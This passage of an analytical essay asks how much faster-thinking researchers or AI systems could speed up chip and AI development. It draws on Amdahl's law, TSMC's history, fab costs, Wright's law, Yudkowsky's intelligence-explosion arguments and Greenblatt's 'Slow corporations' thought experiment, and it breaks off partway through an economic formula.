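| Time in the factory | Length of one cycle | Cycles in three years | Share of the cycle spent in the factory |
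|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (urgent batch) | 11 weeks | 14 | 64% |
| 14 weeks | 18 weeks | 8 to 9 | 78% |
| 20 weeks | 24 weeks | 6 to 7 | 83% |

The four weeks are a guess, and the share depends heavily on that guess. If a generation still takes only six full cycles and every batch is urgent, the wafers spend 42 of the 156 weeks in the factory, or 27%. Engineers would then spend most of the three years measuring, thinking, meeting and repairing things. Chipmakers don't publish the figures needed to calculate the actual share.

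Steps in real development also overlap more than they do in the table. Engineers start new batches before the old ones come out, and one team analyses its wafers while another waits for its own. The longest chain of dependent steps determines the finishing date. That chain includes waiting when the next step needs the wafers, and thinking when the wafers can't start until someone has made a decision.

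### The limit on a partial speed-up

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to computers with many processors. If waiting takes up a share *w* of the time, and thinking becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

As *s* grows without limit, the factor approaches 1/w. With 40% waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would make the whole process only 2.5 times as fast, so a 24-month generation would still take 9.6 months. The table shows how long a 24-month generation would take for different shares of waiting.

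| Share of waiting | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking ten times as fast | Thinking a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.2 months | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 40% | 16.8 months | 11.0 months | 9.6 months |
| Two-thirds | 20.0 months | 16.8 months | 16.0 months |
| 90% | 22.8 months | 21.8 months | 21.6 months |

If waiting takes up 40% of a 24-month chip generation, engineers who think a million times as fast would finish 14.4 months of thinking in 38 seconds and then wait 9.6 months for wafers. Engineers who think only ten times as fast would save 90% of the time that any amount of extra speed could save. Even at a million times the speed, engineers could finish a generation in one month only if waiting took up less than about 4% of the 24 months.

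Chiang's recollections allow a rough estimate of *w*, because TSMC shortened the waiting but not the thinking. He was on the board of Sematech, an American research consortium of chipmakers, and at a dinner the other members asked why TSMC finished a generation so much sooner than they did. He answered that his engineers worked three shifts while theirs worked one, so TSMC's test wafers moved 24 hours a day and theirs only eight. He told them "even if you are twice smarter than me, I still beat you up", because his wafers went three times as fast.

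If tripling the speed of the wafers cut a generation from 24 months to 18, waiting must have taken up about 38% of the rivals' time. If it cut the generation to 12 months, the share was 75%. With infinitely fast thinkers, the rivals would then have finished a generation between 1.3 and 2.7 times as fast. Chiang admitted that three to one was a little exaggerated, because night shifts are less effective. If the wafers moved only twice as fast, the estimates of the waiting share, *w*, rise to between 50% and 100%.

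These estimates are probably too high, because the companies differed in more than their shifts. By Chiang's account, Intel was the first to take the risk of each major new kind of transistor, and TSMC adopted it a generation later. A follower knows the idea works, so it can skip many experiments. Chiang was also responding to what he saw as suspicion that TSMC took technology from its customers, so he had a reason to emphasise hard work.

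### Laboratories that close at night

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky considers the objection that fast thinking may be useless without fast sensors and fast "manipulators", such as robotic hands. He accepts it for some sciences, such as particle physics, which depends on accelerators that are expensive and slow to build, and parts of astronomy, which depend on space telescopes. He writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer might only make them more frustrated about telescope time. Smarter scientists might get more out of existing data, but he sees no obvious way for faster ones to speed up particle physics.

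Pure mathematics is at the other extreme. When he was writing in 2013, almost nothing limited its progress except mathematicians' thinking. Chip development is somewhere in between, since it needs both long reasoning and long waits.

Yudkowsky proposes a test for whether thinking or equipment limits other fields more. If a laboratory closes overnight so that its researchers can sleep, their brains must be slowing it down more than its instruments are. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their equipment's time and would never turn it off at night. Since most laboratories do close, he concludes that "most areas of research are not sensorimotor bounded", meaning that instruments are not the main limit on their speed.

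Scientists who joined an online discussion of the work disputed the premise. One wrote that many laboratories do run all night, with researchers taking shifts to watch the equipment. Another spent about three months designing and building an experiment, then almost a year collecting data around the clock. Cutting the design and building time to zero would have made that project only about 1.25 times as fast. The same scientist later spent a good 60% of a research job keeping a cluster of computers running while waiting for code to finish. A third started programs in the afternoon and collected the results the next morning.

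A defender of the test replied that faster researchers would not obviously speed up laboratories that run all night, but still expected them to help up to a point. Others disagreed about whether someone who watches equipment is a researcher or a technician. The distinction matters because a technician on the night shift may be collecting data that no researcher will have time to study for weeks.

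The test works badly for chips in both directions. Chiang points out that chip factories run day and night because their machines lose value so quickly that idle hours are expensive. An all-night factory therefore doesn't show that engineers are waiting for it. Laboratories that closed at night, like those of TSMC's rivals, would count as limited by their researchers. But they lacked people to move wafers and repair machines at night. When a machine broke down at two in the morning, TSMC called in an engineer, while an American company waited until people arrived at eight. A technician or a robot could have done this work at night without anyone thinking faster.

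A better version of the test would check whether finished test wafers wait for engineers to study them or engineers wait for results. If the wafers wait, thinking is the slower part, and if the engineers wait, the factory is. Either can happen whether or not the laboratory closes at night.

### TSMC's Night Hawk programme

Nobody has tried engineers who think faster, but TSMC once tried to give a single project more thinking hours per day. Liu (2014), in *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal*, reported that the company had put more than 400 research specialists on its 10-nanometre process in three shifts, with 30% more base pay and 50% more in bonuses than their colleagues. The company's chairman, Morris Chang, directly led the project, codenamed "Night Hawk Program", which aimed to overtake Intel within two years.

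If three shifts could hand over their work perfectly, they would resemble one team that thinks three times as fast. If 40% of a 24-month generation is waiting, Amdahl's law predicts that such a team would finish it in 14.4 months. In practice, people lose time explaining their reasoning to the next shift, and they think less well at night. Engineers who thought three times as fast would have neither problem, so Night Hawk tests a weaker change than the one Yudkowsky imagines.

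TSMC's 10-nanometre process arrived in 2016, the year the company had promised. In June 2014, Chang expected the first designs to be ready for manufacture in about a year, and general production in 2016. TSMC reports that customers began handing over designs in the first quarter of 2016, at least six months later than he had expected, and that production began to ramp up in the fourth quarter. Production on the 16-nanometre process had begun to ramp up about five quarters earlier, in the third quarter of 2015. McLellan, who expected a 7-nanometre process in 2017, described this pace as introducing generations at twice the rate of Moore's law.

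The names of the generations exaggerate that pace, because some generations are small steps, which take less time whoever does the research. McLellan notes that the 16-nanometre process used the same wiring as the 20-nanometre one and so packed transistors about as densely. Chiang told the Computer History Museum that TSMC's 10-nanometre process was closer in dimensions to Intel's 14-nanometre one, and that a company could reach a number first without being ahead.

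Several other things changed along with the night shifts. TSMC had what Chang called a "very important customer" working closely on the process, and such a customer brings money and a firm deadline. The engineers had higher pay and the chairman's attention. TSMC was moving quickly on 7 nanometres at the same time. Without a similar project run on ordinary hours, we can't separate the effect of the night shifts from these other factors.

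People in the industry disagree about whether the programme worked. TrendForce, a market research firm, says the TSMC executive Wei-Jen Lo designed it and credits it with getting the company through the transition to 10 nanometres. But IT之家's *台积电：研发靠脑力不靠工时，24小时“夜猫子”计划仅半年即失败* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Y. P. Chyn, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, told students in October 2026 that a 24-hour research plan called "Night Owl" had failed after about six months. He said the plan dated from a time when TSMC was behind its foreign competitors.

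Chyn may have meant Night Hawk, since the names and aims are so similar, but he did not give a year or a chip generation. His plan was for TSMC to gain time by working around the clock while Americans worked eight hours. Chiang had described the same idea to the Sematech board more than a decade before Night Hawk, so Chyn could have been describing an earlier attempt.

His explanation was that research depends on thinking, judgment and innovation, which longer hours don't supply. Taken at face value, this favours Yudkowsky's side. If the wafers had been the main obstacle, keeping them moving all night should have helped, as Chiang believed it did. But Chiang's engineers may already have had development wafers moving day and night, in which case a later programme could only have added tired people studying the same results. Chyn's experience is evidence against adding hours of human labour,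 but it doesn't show what better or faster thinking would achieve.

TSMC's next change suggests that handing work from one group to another takes time, even when the engineers are clever and wafers are processed quickly. Research engineers used to finish a process and then hand it to the factory, and Chyn said this sequence had gone badly. The company now brings in the factory's engineers early so that the two groups overlap, an approach it calls "One Team". For the 2-nanometre generation, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Forms Task Force to Accelerate 2nm Chip Production* reported that TSMC was moving 700 employees to support the work and planned pilot production at two sites at once. Faster researchers would explain a process more quickly, but factory staff working at normal speed would still need time to learn it.

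The reorganisation has not restored the two-year interval between generations that the same report gives for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre processes.

### Can better thinking shorten the wait?

A team that chose its experiments better would need fewer learning cycles and so spend less time waiting, whereas Amdahl's law treats the waiting as fixed. Chiang gives an example from his early days at TSMC, when the research group had only 120 people with little experience. One transistor designer would pick the first combination of settings that met the requirements, without checking whether a small deviation would ruin the result. Factories always deviate a little, so a design like that is likely to fail later and require another cycle. A better designer avoids this by thinking for longer before making a wafer.

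The same arithmetic applies to Chiang's boast about beating rivals who were twice as smart. Suppose those rivals needed only three cycles instead of six, but each cycle took three times as long as TSMC's. They would take as long as nine TSMC cycles and lose. Rivals who needed only two cycles would tie.

At least one cycle is necessary, because somebody has to make the chip to find out whether it works. An urgent batch takes about seven weeks, compared with 78 weeks for the eighteen-month generation in Yudkowsky's example. Minds that got everything right the first time would therefore finish a generation about 11 times as fast as human engineers, before counting any reliability tests. Thinking faster would not raise that figure unless they also changed the factory.

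Faster researchers probably couldn't get a new chip generation right the first time. At the 0.18-micrometre generation, TSMC chose a new insulating material that engineers could spin onto the wafer as a liquid. It was cheaper, left a flatter surface, and passed all the reliability tests in the research laboratory. A reliability problem appeared only when the factory made wafers in large numbers, and the engineers worked through Christmas and the New Year holidays to put the old material back. Texas Instruments had the same experience, and neither company's engineers had foreseen the problem.

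The lesson helped TSMC in the next major generation, when the industry switched its wiring from aluminium to copper. IBM had worked on copper for more than ten years and chose another spin-on insulator to go with it. TSMC had no experience with copper, but Chiang refused to use a spin-on material again and chose a different insulator. IBM's material had reliability problems, and TSMC became the first company to ship wafers that combined copper with the new type of insulator. TSMC's bad experience in the factory had proved more useful than IBM's decade of research. Faster researchers might have worked out from physics how the material would behave, but TSMC learned it by processing wafers.

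Yudkowsky answers that people extract very little from the data they already have. He asks readers to imagine a civilisation in a box that examines every observation as closely as a codebreaker would and plans each action to get better tools as soon as possible. Chip factories would give such a civilisation plenty to study, as TSMC's equipment produces over a million data points per second, according to McLellan. But these data describe the processes a factory already runs, and a new generation involves materials and shapes the factory has not yet used. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that some results in computer science indicate that learners who can ask their own questions learn at a fundamentally different rate from those who can only read the answers to questions already asked.

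Faster minds could also run more variants at once, by splitting each batch more finely or running many short loops side by side, which would help wherever the variants don't depend on one another. Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to expect limits. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and could have afforded to double its researchers but didn't, so he infers that its most valuable discoveries had to follow earlier ones. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. Intel would have had just as little reason to double its engineers if they were waiting for wafers.

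The remaining way to save time is to speed up the factory. That requires new instruments, which are slow to build. Yudkowsky compares them to the delayed neutrons in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. About 0.6% of the neutrons came from the later decay of fission products rather than from fission itself. The reaction could not grow without these delayed neutrons, so its intensity doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had sustained the same growth per step, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Slow instruments could similarly hold back an intelligence explosion if each round of improvement had to wait for them.

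His way around this is to avoid slow factories. He suggests that a superintelligence able to predict how proteins fold could order custom proteins from laboratories that deliver in as little as three days, then use them to build molecular machines. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single protein structures, but molecular machines of this kind have not followed. That is weak evidence against him, because he was describing a far more capable system, but it does show that predicting protein structures was not the only obstacle. Even in his scenario, the fast mind waits 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive.

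Some parts of the cycle are already much faster for existing factories. If Nvidia's software cuts mask calculation from two weeks to one night, an 18-week cycle that needs new masks becomes about a tenth shorter. Better light sources for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the newest way of printing patterns, also helped TSMC learn faster in 2016. The gains on the factory floor have been smaller. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 2026 industry analysis that associates AI with 3% to 5% more output from equipment in selected uses. More output per machine shortens the queues, but it doesn't speed up the steps each wafer goes through.

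## Do money and factories set the pace?

After a process works on test wafers, a company still has to put it into factories big enough to supply customers, so a denser transistor can exist in the laboratory for years before anyone can buy it. Money doesn't speed up inventing a chip generation and producing it in volume equally. A company can sell five times as many chips without shrinking its transistors.

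TSMC's next generation, A14, is in that position. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive C.C. Wei reported close to 90% device performance on an internal test chip and close to 90% yield on a 256-megabit memory test. The company still plans risk production for 2027 and volume production for 2028. Its engineers still have problems to solve, because the last tenth of the performance may be the hardest and memory is simpler to make than a processor. But much of the remaining time is for building capacity and for customers to finish their designs. Wei said it takes five to seven years to go from developing a process to using it for high-volume production.

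### What a factory costs

At the same meeting TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. Wei expected the new money to pay for four or more plants, including some for packaging, or at most about $25 billion each. A leading-edge fab cost a little over $1 billion in the mid-1990s. The cost has therefore risen roughly 20-fold in thirty years, doubling about every seven years, compared with every four years in earlier decades. The comparison is rough because today's plants are also much larger. Machines make up most of the cost. One extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine costs around $200 million, and ASML typically needs a year or more to deliver it.

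A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach volume production, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Chipmakers overlap the work on successive generations, so these times don't limit how often a new generation arrives, but the cost of building several fabs at once might.

TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, about eight times what it spent on research in 2025. Roughly three-quarters of that, or $46 billion, is for advanced processes. If chip generations came every year instead of every three years, and each still needed as much new equipment, this spending would rise to about $140 billion a year, or four-fifths of the company's expected revenue for 2026. The actual share would be lower, because TSMC already converts 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips, and better chips would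 bring in more revenue. Even so, tripling the pace of invention without making factories cheaper would put a severe strain on TSMC's finances.

TSMC is not short of money now. At the end of June 2026 it held $110 billion in cash and securities, more than the $101 billion it had invested in the previous three years. Wei's difficulty is judging how many chips people will want several years ahead. He joked that each customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres so that its chips won't end up in storage.

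In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, AI progress fizzles out. Moore's law ends partly because faster chips accomplish little more than the previous ones, so Intel has too little reason to build new factories. Faster engineers could not solve that problem just by designing still faster chips, unless the engineers were themselves valuable programs that ran on the chips. Each better chip would then do more useful work for its owner.

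### Thirty-three years to a new kind of light

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is the chip industry's best-known example of a long delay. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 in the machines chipmakers used before. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, reported the first images printed with EUV in 1986. Chipmakers began using it in volume production 33 years later, in 2019.

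Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light at best, which leaves only about 2% after eleven reflections. The light source therefore has to be very strong. It fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second. A first pulse flattens each droplet, and a second turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. Early sources produced a few watts, but factories needed about 250.

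A lack of ideas explains little of the first decade, since the principle was known and suitable mirrors existed. Ideas mattered more later. For example, flattening the droplets before the main pulse produced several times as much light from the same laser, and faster thinkers might have adopted it years earlier.

Funding explains more of the early delay. In the mid-1990s the US government stopped paying for EUV research at its national laboratories, and a group of companies led by Intel took over the cost in 1997. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML and contribute about €1.4 billion to its research. Meanwhile, chipmakers had found ways to print finer patterns with the old light by exposing the same layer several times, which made EUV less urgent.

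Experiments took up much of the time after 2001, when the laboratories finished a full-scale prototype. Engineers had to run the sources for long periods to learn how the tin fouled the mirrors. They also had to develop light-sensitive coatings and masks with almost no defects. They needed scarce, expensive machines for these trials, and each generation took years to build.

Nobody can divide the 33 years exactly among the causes, because the causes were connected. Weak light sources discouraged investors, and less money meant fewer machines to experiment on. If thinking took half the time, engineers who thought ten times as fast would have finished in about 18 years, around 2004. If it took a fifth, they would have finished in 27 years, around 2013.

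### How far the industry chose its schedule

From the early 1990s the American chip industry published roadmaps that listed the feature sizes it would need and when, and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. An international version followed, and its last edition came out in 2016. The roadmaps helped toolmakers, material suppliers and chipmakers aim for the same date, which mattered because a chipmaker gained little from finishing a process early if the lithography machine for it didn't exist yet.

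The interval between chip generations was about three years until the mid-1990s, then fell to about two. The economist Dale Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, linked the faster fall in computer prices after 1995 to this change. Later roadmaps repeatedly forecast a return to three years, but for some time companies kept moving faster than forecast. The pace rose by half although engineers thought no faster than before, so the three-year interval can't have been a physical minimum, and competition gave companies a reason to shorten it.

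This gives some support to a possibility Yudkowsky raised in a footnote, that Intel set its research spending to match what the industry expected of Moore's law. He imagined the true difficulty of chipmaking as a much more irregular curve, rising steeply in some years and gently in others, and Intel adjusting its spending to compensate. He thought the idea was testable in principle, because somebody at Intel would have had to make those decisions. Such steering could have produced the 18-fold rise in research effort, but the same rise would appear if every firm raced as fast as it could on a problem that kept getting harder.

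A target date cannot make a process work before it is ready, though it can delay one that is. Intel had plenty of money and a great deal to lose, but its 10-nanometre process, planned for about 2016, did not reach volume production until 2019. Intel would have kept to the schedule if it were only a convention.

The effect of faster engineers would then depend on where they worked. If they all worked at TSMC, they would finish their part early and wait for ASML and the other suppliers. If they worked across the whole industry, companies would probably bring their dates forward, as they did in the 1990s. Competition would push companies to do this, though a leader without close rivals would feel less pressure. So a schedule chosen by companies would probably delay the effect of faster engineers by a generation or so without cancelling it.

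TSMC still chooses some of its dates by cost. At the end of 2023, ASML delivered to Intel the first of its newest EUV machines, called High-NA, which print finer detail than ordinary EUV machines. TSMC intends to start using them in 2030, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of its October 2026 earnings call. Wei's reason was that the technology would by then be mature and cheap enough for volume production. Faster engineers at ASML could bring that date forward, but only by making the machines cheaper or more reliable.

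### Wright's law

Burg and Ausubel's suggestion that firms wait to earn back their money treats production as a cause of delay. It may also be a cause of progress, as in the experience curve, where each doubling of total output cuts cost by a steady percentage. The best-known form of the curve is Wright's law, after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936. If *X* is cumulative output and *w* measures how quickly a manufacturer learns, the cost of one unit is

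c = c₀X⁻ʷ.

If cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that X = eᵍᵗ, the equation becomes

c = c₀e⁻ʷᵍᵗ.

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by a fixed percentage, and output grows exponentially, then cost falls by a constant percentage per year, as a cost version of Moore's law predicts. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. As long as output keeps growing exponentially, nobody can tell from the cost curve alone whether time or output is responsible.

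The two laws give different predictions only when growth in output changes. Suppose output doubles every year and cost falls 30% a year. Moore's law links that fall to the passage of time, while Wright's law links it to the doubling of cumulative output. If output then stays at its current level, Moore's law predicts that cost will fall 88% over the next six years. Wright's law predicts a fall of only 51%, because cumulative output would take two years to double and another four to double again.

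Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data available up to then and checked the forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind. Output had grown roughly exponentially for most of the technologies, so the formulas gave nearly the same forecasts.

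The Second World War came closer to an experiment, because the US government ordered aircraft, ships and weapons out of need, not because they had become cheap, and output rose too abruptly to follow a smooth trend. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used records of this production to separate the effect of cumulative output from that of passing time. Each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

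If cost reductions in chips divided the same way, and faster engineers sped up only the half that came with time, engineers who thought twice as fast would make costs fall 1.5 times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast would make them fall 5.5 times as fast. This is more favourable to Yudkowsky than Amdahl's law, which puts a ceiling on the gain, because the two sources of improvement add up and neither limits the other. But the wartime result applies poorly to chips. Factories in the war mostly made more of a known design, while chip engineers need test wafers to invent the next one. The time trend also reflects everything except output, including better materials from other industries as well as thinking.

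Engineers who learned more from each wafer would raise *w*, and chip production leaves them plenty to learn. In 2026, TSMC expected its 3-nanometre process to reach the company's average profit margin only in the second half of the year, almost four years after volume production began. The margin rose slowly partly because TSMC was paying off equipment, so the delay doesn't measure learning alone.

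The AI boom should be a good test of Wright's law, since chip orders rose for reasons mostly unrelated to cost. So far the results are hard to interpret, because prices during a shortage are a poor guide to costs. For example, Wei told analysts that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin.

### Building round the clock

TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, Japan, is a good test of how far extra labour can shorten construction. Crews started in April 2022 and worked in shifts day and night. They finished the building in about 20 months, and volume production began in December 2024, 32 months after construction started. TSMC's first Arizona factory, begun in April 2021, took about 43 months to reach volume production.

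On these dates, the Kumamoto project went about 1.3 times as fast as the Arizona one, though not only because of its night shifts. The Arizona plant makes far more advanced chips, and TSMC struggled to find enough experienced workers to install its equipment there. At Kumamoto, engineers spent about a year after the building was finished installing machines and testing the process before volume production began. Even if crews had put up the building instantly, the project would still have taken that year, so it could have gone at most about 2.7 times as fast as it did.

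Night shifts suit construction better than research, where TSMC's attempts at round-the-clock work had disputed results. One crew can continue pouring concrete where another stopped without needing to know what the first was thinking. For the same reason, construction gains less from faster thought. Better planning could remove idle days between trades and catch design errors before anyone builds them, but it would not make concrete set sooner.

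### What the AI boom sped up

The growth in spending on AI chips since 2023 shows how far spending can raise computing capacity with the same engineers. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Computing power per dollar rose only about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. If the 2.5-fold and 49% rates apply to the same chips, spending grew about 1.7-fold a year, and more than half of the growth in capacity came from buying more chips rather than better ones.

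An AI chip mainly needs logic, memory and packaging. Factories make the logic, which does the calculating, on advanced processes. Other companies supply high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips that feed data to the logic. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon. By the industry estimates that Epoch AI uses, TSMC's capacity for this packaging rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. This nearly fivefold expansion in two years was far faster than any recorded growth in transistor density, and it required no new generation of chips.

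The shortage then moved. The four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Packaging was the tightest constraint until early 2025, and memory took over as TSMC expanded, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also found that memory made up 63% of what these companies spent on chip components by the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. Customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and even for its EUV machines. Epoch AI still expects the shortage to last through 2027. Memory stayed scarce despite the available money because new lines take time to build.

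For logic, much of the extra money went into a generation that already existed. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process that has reached its target, but in April 2026 it announced three more fabs for its 3-nanometre process, which had been in volume production since late 2022. In October the company added another in Taiwan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, and brought forward a 3-nanometre fab in Arizona to the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reports. TSMC also expects its output of 2-nanometre chips to double in 2027, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

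TSMC kept 2028 as the date for A14, its next generation, in April, July and October, even as it raised its 2026 investment from an original range of $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. In July customers were submitting A14 designs ahead of schedule, but this faster design work did not bring production forward. A14 will come about two and a half to three years after the 2-nanometre process and pack transistors close to 20% more densely, so the investment boom has not restored the old two-year pace.

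This is good evidence that money can't hurry a generation already well under way, but weaker evidence about what money can do over a longer period. If a generation takes five to seven years, engineers had settled much of A14 before the largest sums arrived, and extra spending from 2024 onwards would mainly affect generations due around 2030. The boom also tested only the effect of money, because it gave TSMC more fabs but did not make its engineers think faster.

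### Could faster engineers build better factories?

Yudkowsky expects investment to flow to whatever is holding progress back. If factories were the obstacle, engineers with time to spare would work on making them cheaper and quicker to build. This is the best reply to the capital argument, because today's costs and construction times are themselves results of engineering.

Some gains need no new factory. TSMC plans a variant of A14 called A13 for 2029, a year after the original. It shrinks the printed pattern to 97% of its width and height, so each chip takes up about 6% less area (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94). That is about a third of the density gain of the whole A14 generation, and customers can carry over their A14 designs. Faster engineers could probably find more of these refinements, and find them sooner, until the process had no room left for improvement.

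Larger savings would have to come from the machines, since they account for most of a fab's cost. Engineers would need to design lithography, etching and deposition tools that cost less or process more wafers per hour. Toolmakers would then have to build prototypes, test them and supply them in quantity, which can take a long time when the physics is difficult, as it did with EUV. Speeding up TSMC's engineers would help little here unless ASML's engineers sped up too.

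Thinking is also a poor substitute for experience running factories. Tesla and SpaceX have started a well-funded chip factory project called Terafab. Wei responded in April that the business has "no shortcuts". By October the companies were discussing a partnership with TSMC, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared plant. The talks had not produced an agreement, but they suggest that even a rich newcomer may see value in an experienced operator.

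Better factories would also be slow to arrive, because engineers would have to build the first improved one at the old speed. Suppose a factory takes three years from the start of construction to volume production, and the lessons from each one let engineers finish the next in 30% less time. The first three would take 3, 2.1 and about 1.5 years, or 6.6 years in all. If each factory kept taking 30% less time than the last, the infinite series would add up to ten years. Yudkowsky's series, in which each generation of chips doubles its designers' speed, adds up to three years. The first factory alone would take that long, however quickly its designers thought.

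## What would a slowed-down research company achieve?

Slow researchers are easier to imagine than very fast engineers, because most people have had too little time for a job but have never seen anyone work that fast. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses slow researchers to estimate how much AI research would speed up if AI systems did all of it. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, argues that anyone who expects slow researchers to achieve very little should expect fast ones to achieve a great deal.

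AI experiments run on computers instead of wafers, but people disagree about the same question as they do with chips, which is what happens when researchers think faster but the machines running their experiments don't speed up.

### Three companies with the same computing power

Greenblatt imagines three companies that use the same total amount of computing power. The table measures it in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

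| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company today | Similar to a leading AI company that has hired quickly | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

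NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI systems have taken over its research. AutomatedCorp's 50 years are subjective. Its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, partly because they work around the clock, so they do 50 years of work in each calendar year.

SlowCorp has so many chips only because Greenblatt keeps total compute fixed. He asks readers to ignore how this would affect individual experiments, so AutomatedCorp can't spend five years on one training run, and SlowCorp isn't penalized because a run that normally takes months doesn't fit into a week.

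Greenblatt guesses that SlowCorp would achieve in its week at most what NormalCorp achieves in a tenth of its year. He reasons that if having that much less thinking slows progress by a factor of ten, having that much more should speed it up by at least a factor of ten. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times.

He tries to make the two steps comparable. Large groups waste more effort than small ones, so he cuts SlowCorp's staff to a fifth and multiplies AutomatedCorp's by 50, assuming that each change alters the amount of useful work by a factor of about three. He also admits that a week is awkwardly short for human work, since people need time to get started, and suggests that readers could give SlowCorp two weeks.

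### The slow aliens

Someone who accepts that SlowCorp would do worse than NormalCorp but denies that AutomatedCorp would do better has to believe that faster thinking stops helping at about human speed. Greenblatt responds by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people, do research about as well as a median human researcher, and have as much computing power as we do. For them, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp would be much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. If they concluded that faster thinking would hardly help, they would be wrong, and he sees no general reason to think humans are in a different position.

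He accepts that evidence about our actual position could answer the argument, but it would have to come from a detailed understanding of how thinking and computing combine, or from experiments that changed the amount of labour. Hanson's preferred method, forecasting from the record of similar cases, wouldn't help, because the aliens could use it too and would reach the same wrong conclusion.

The alien thought experiment shows that we can't assume human researchers are near the point where experiments limit progress more than thinking speed does. But it doesn't show that we are far from that point, because minds of any speed could make the same argument. Engineers who already thought a million times as fast as people could use it to predict a large gain from thinking another 50 times as fast, and they would be wrong if each batch of test wafers still took seven weeks.

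### What readers objected to

One reader who commented on *Slow corporations* thought SlowCorp would do badly for the wrong reason, namely that nobody knows how to use its 625,000 chips per researcher. AI developers have built their methods around the present balance of people and computers, and a company that suddenly had a very different balance would struggle. In a world that had always had few researchers and many chips, developers would have learned to finish the largest training runs in a day and automated much more of the tuning. SlowCorp would do far better there, though the reader couldn't say how much.

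This objection removes much of the support for the tenfold loss, since the sudden change causes part of that loss. It is a weaker objection to the predicted gain. The same reader thought AutomatedCorp would also start with unsuitable methods but would have plenty of thinking time to replace them.

Another reader accepted the general picture but expected a speed-up nearer 10 than 20, because some work has to happen in sequence. A thousand research groups working side by side might each find the same 20 insights. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and better, so the speed-up doesn't depend on having more of them. Even if crowding made each added worker much less useful, 50 times as many workers would achieve about as much as the original workers would at five times their speed.

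Greenblatt himself raises another objection, using the example of a farmer who grows wheat with land and water. Cutting the water to a hundredth would ruin the harvest, but increasing it a hundredfold would hardly improve it. AI companies may have a similar balance between researchers and computers. He doubts that the balance is so delicate, because the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that began the current wave of AI, and has remained useful throughout.

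A reader answered that the important quantity is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which has not grown in the same way because the models grew too. Another reader agreed, noting that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and guessed that developers test new methods at no less than about a hundredth of the final scale. Greenblatt thought AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that using a thousandth of the computing power would set the company back a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which it would soon recover by going 20 times as fast. He added that if developers could learn nothing about large models from small experiments, they would have had to abandon their old methods, yet they still use many of them.

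### The symmetry in numbers

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, and it shows when the inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp holds:

Y = (0.5L^ρ + 0.5K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

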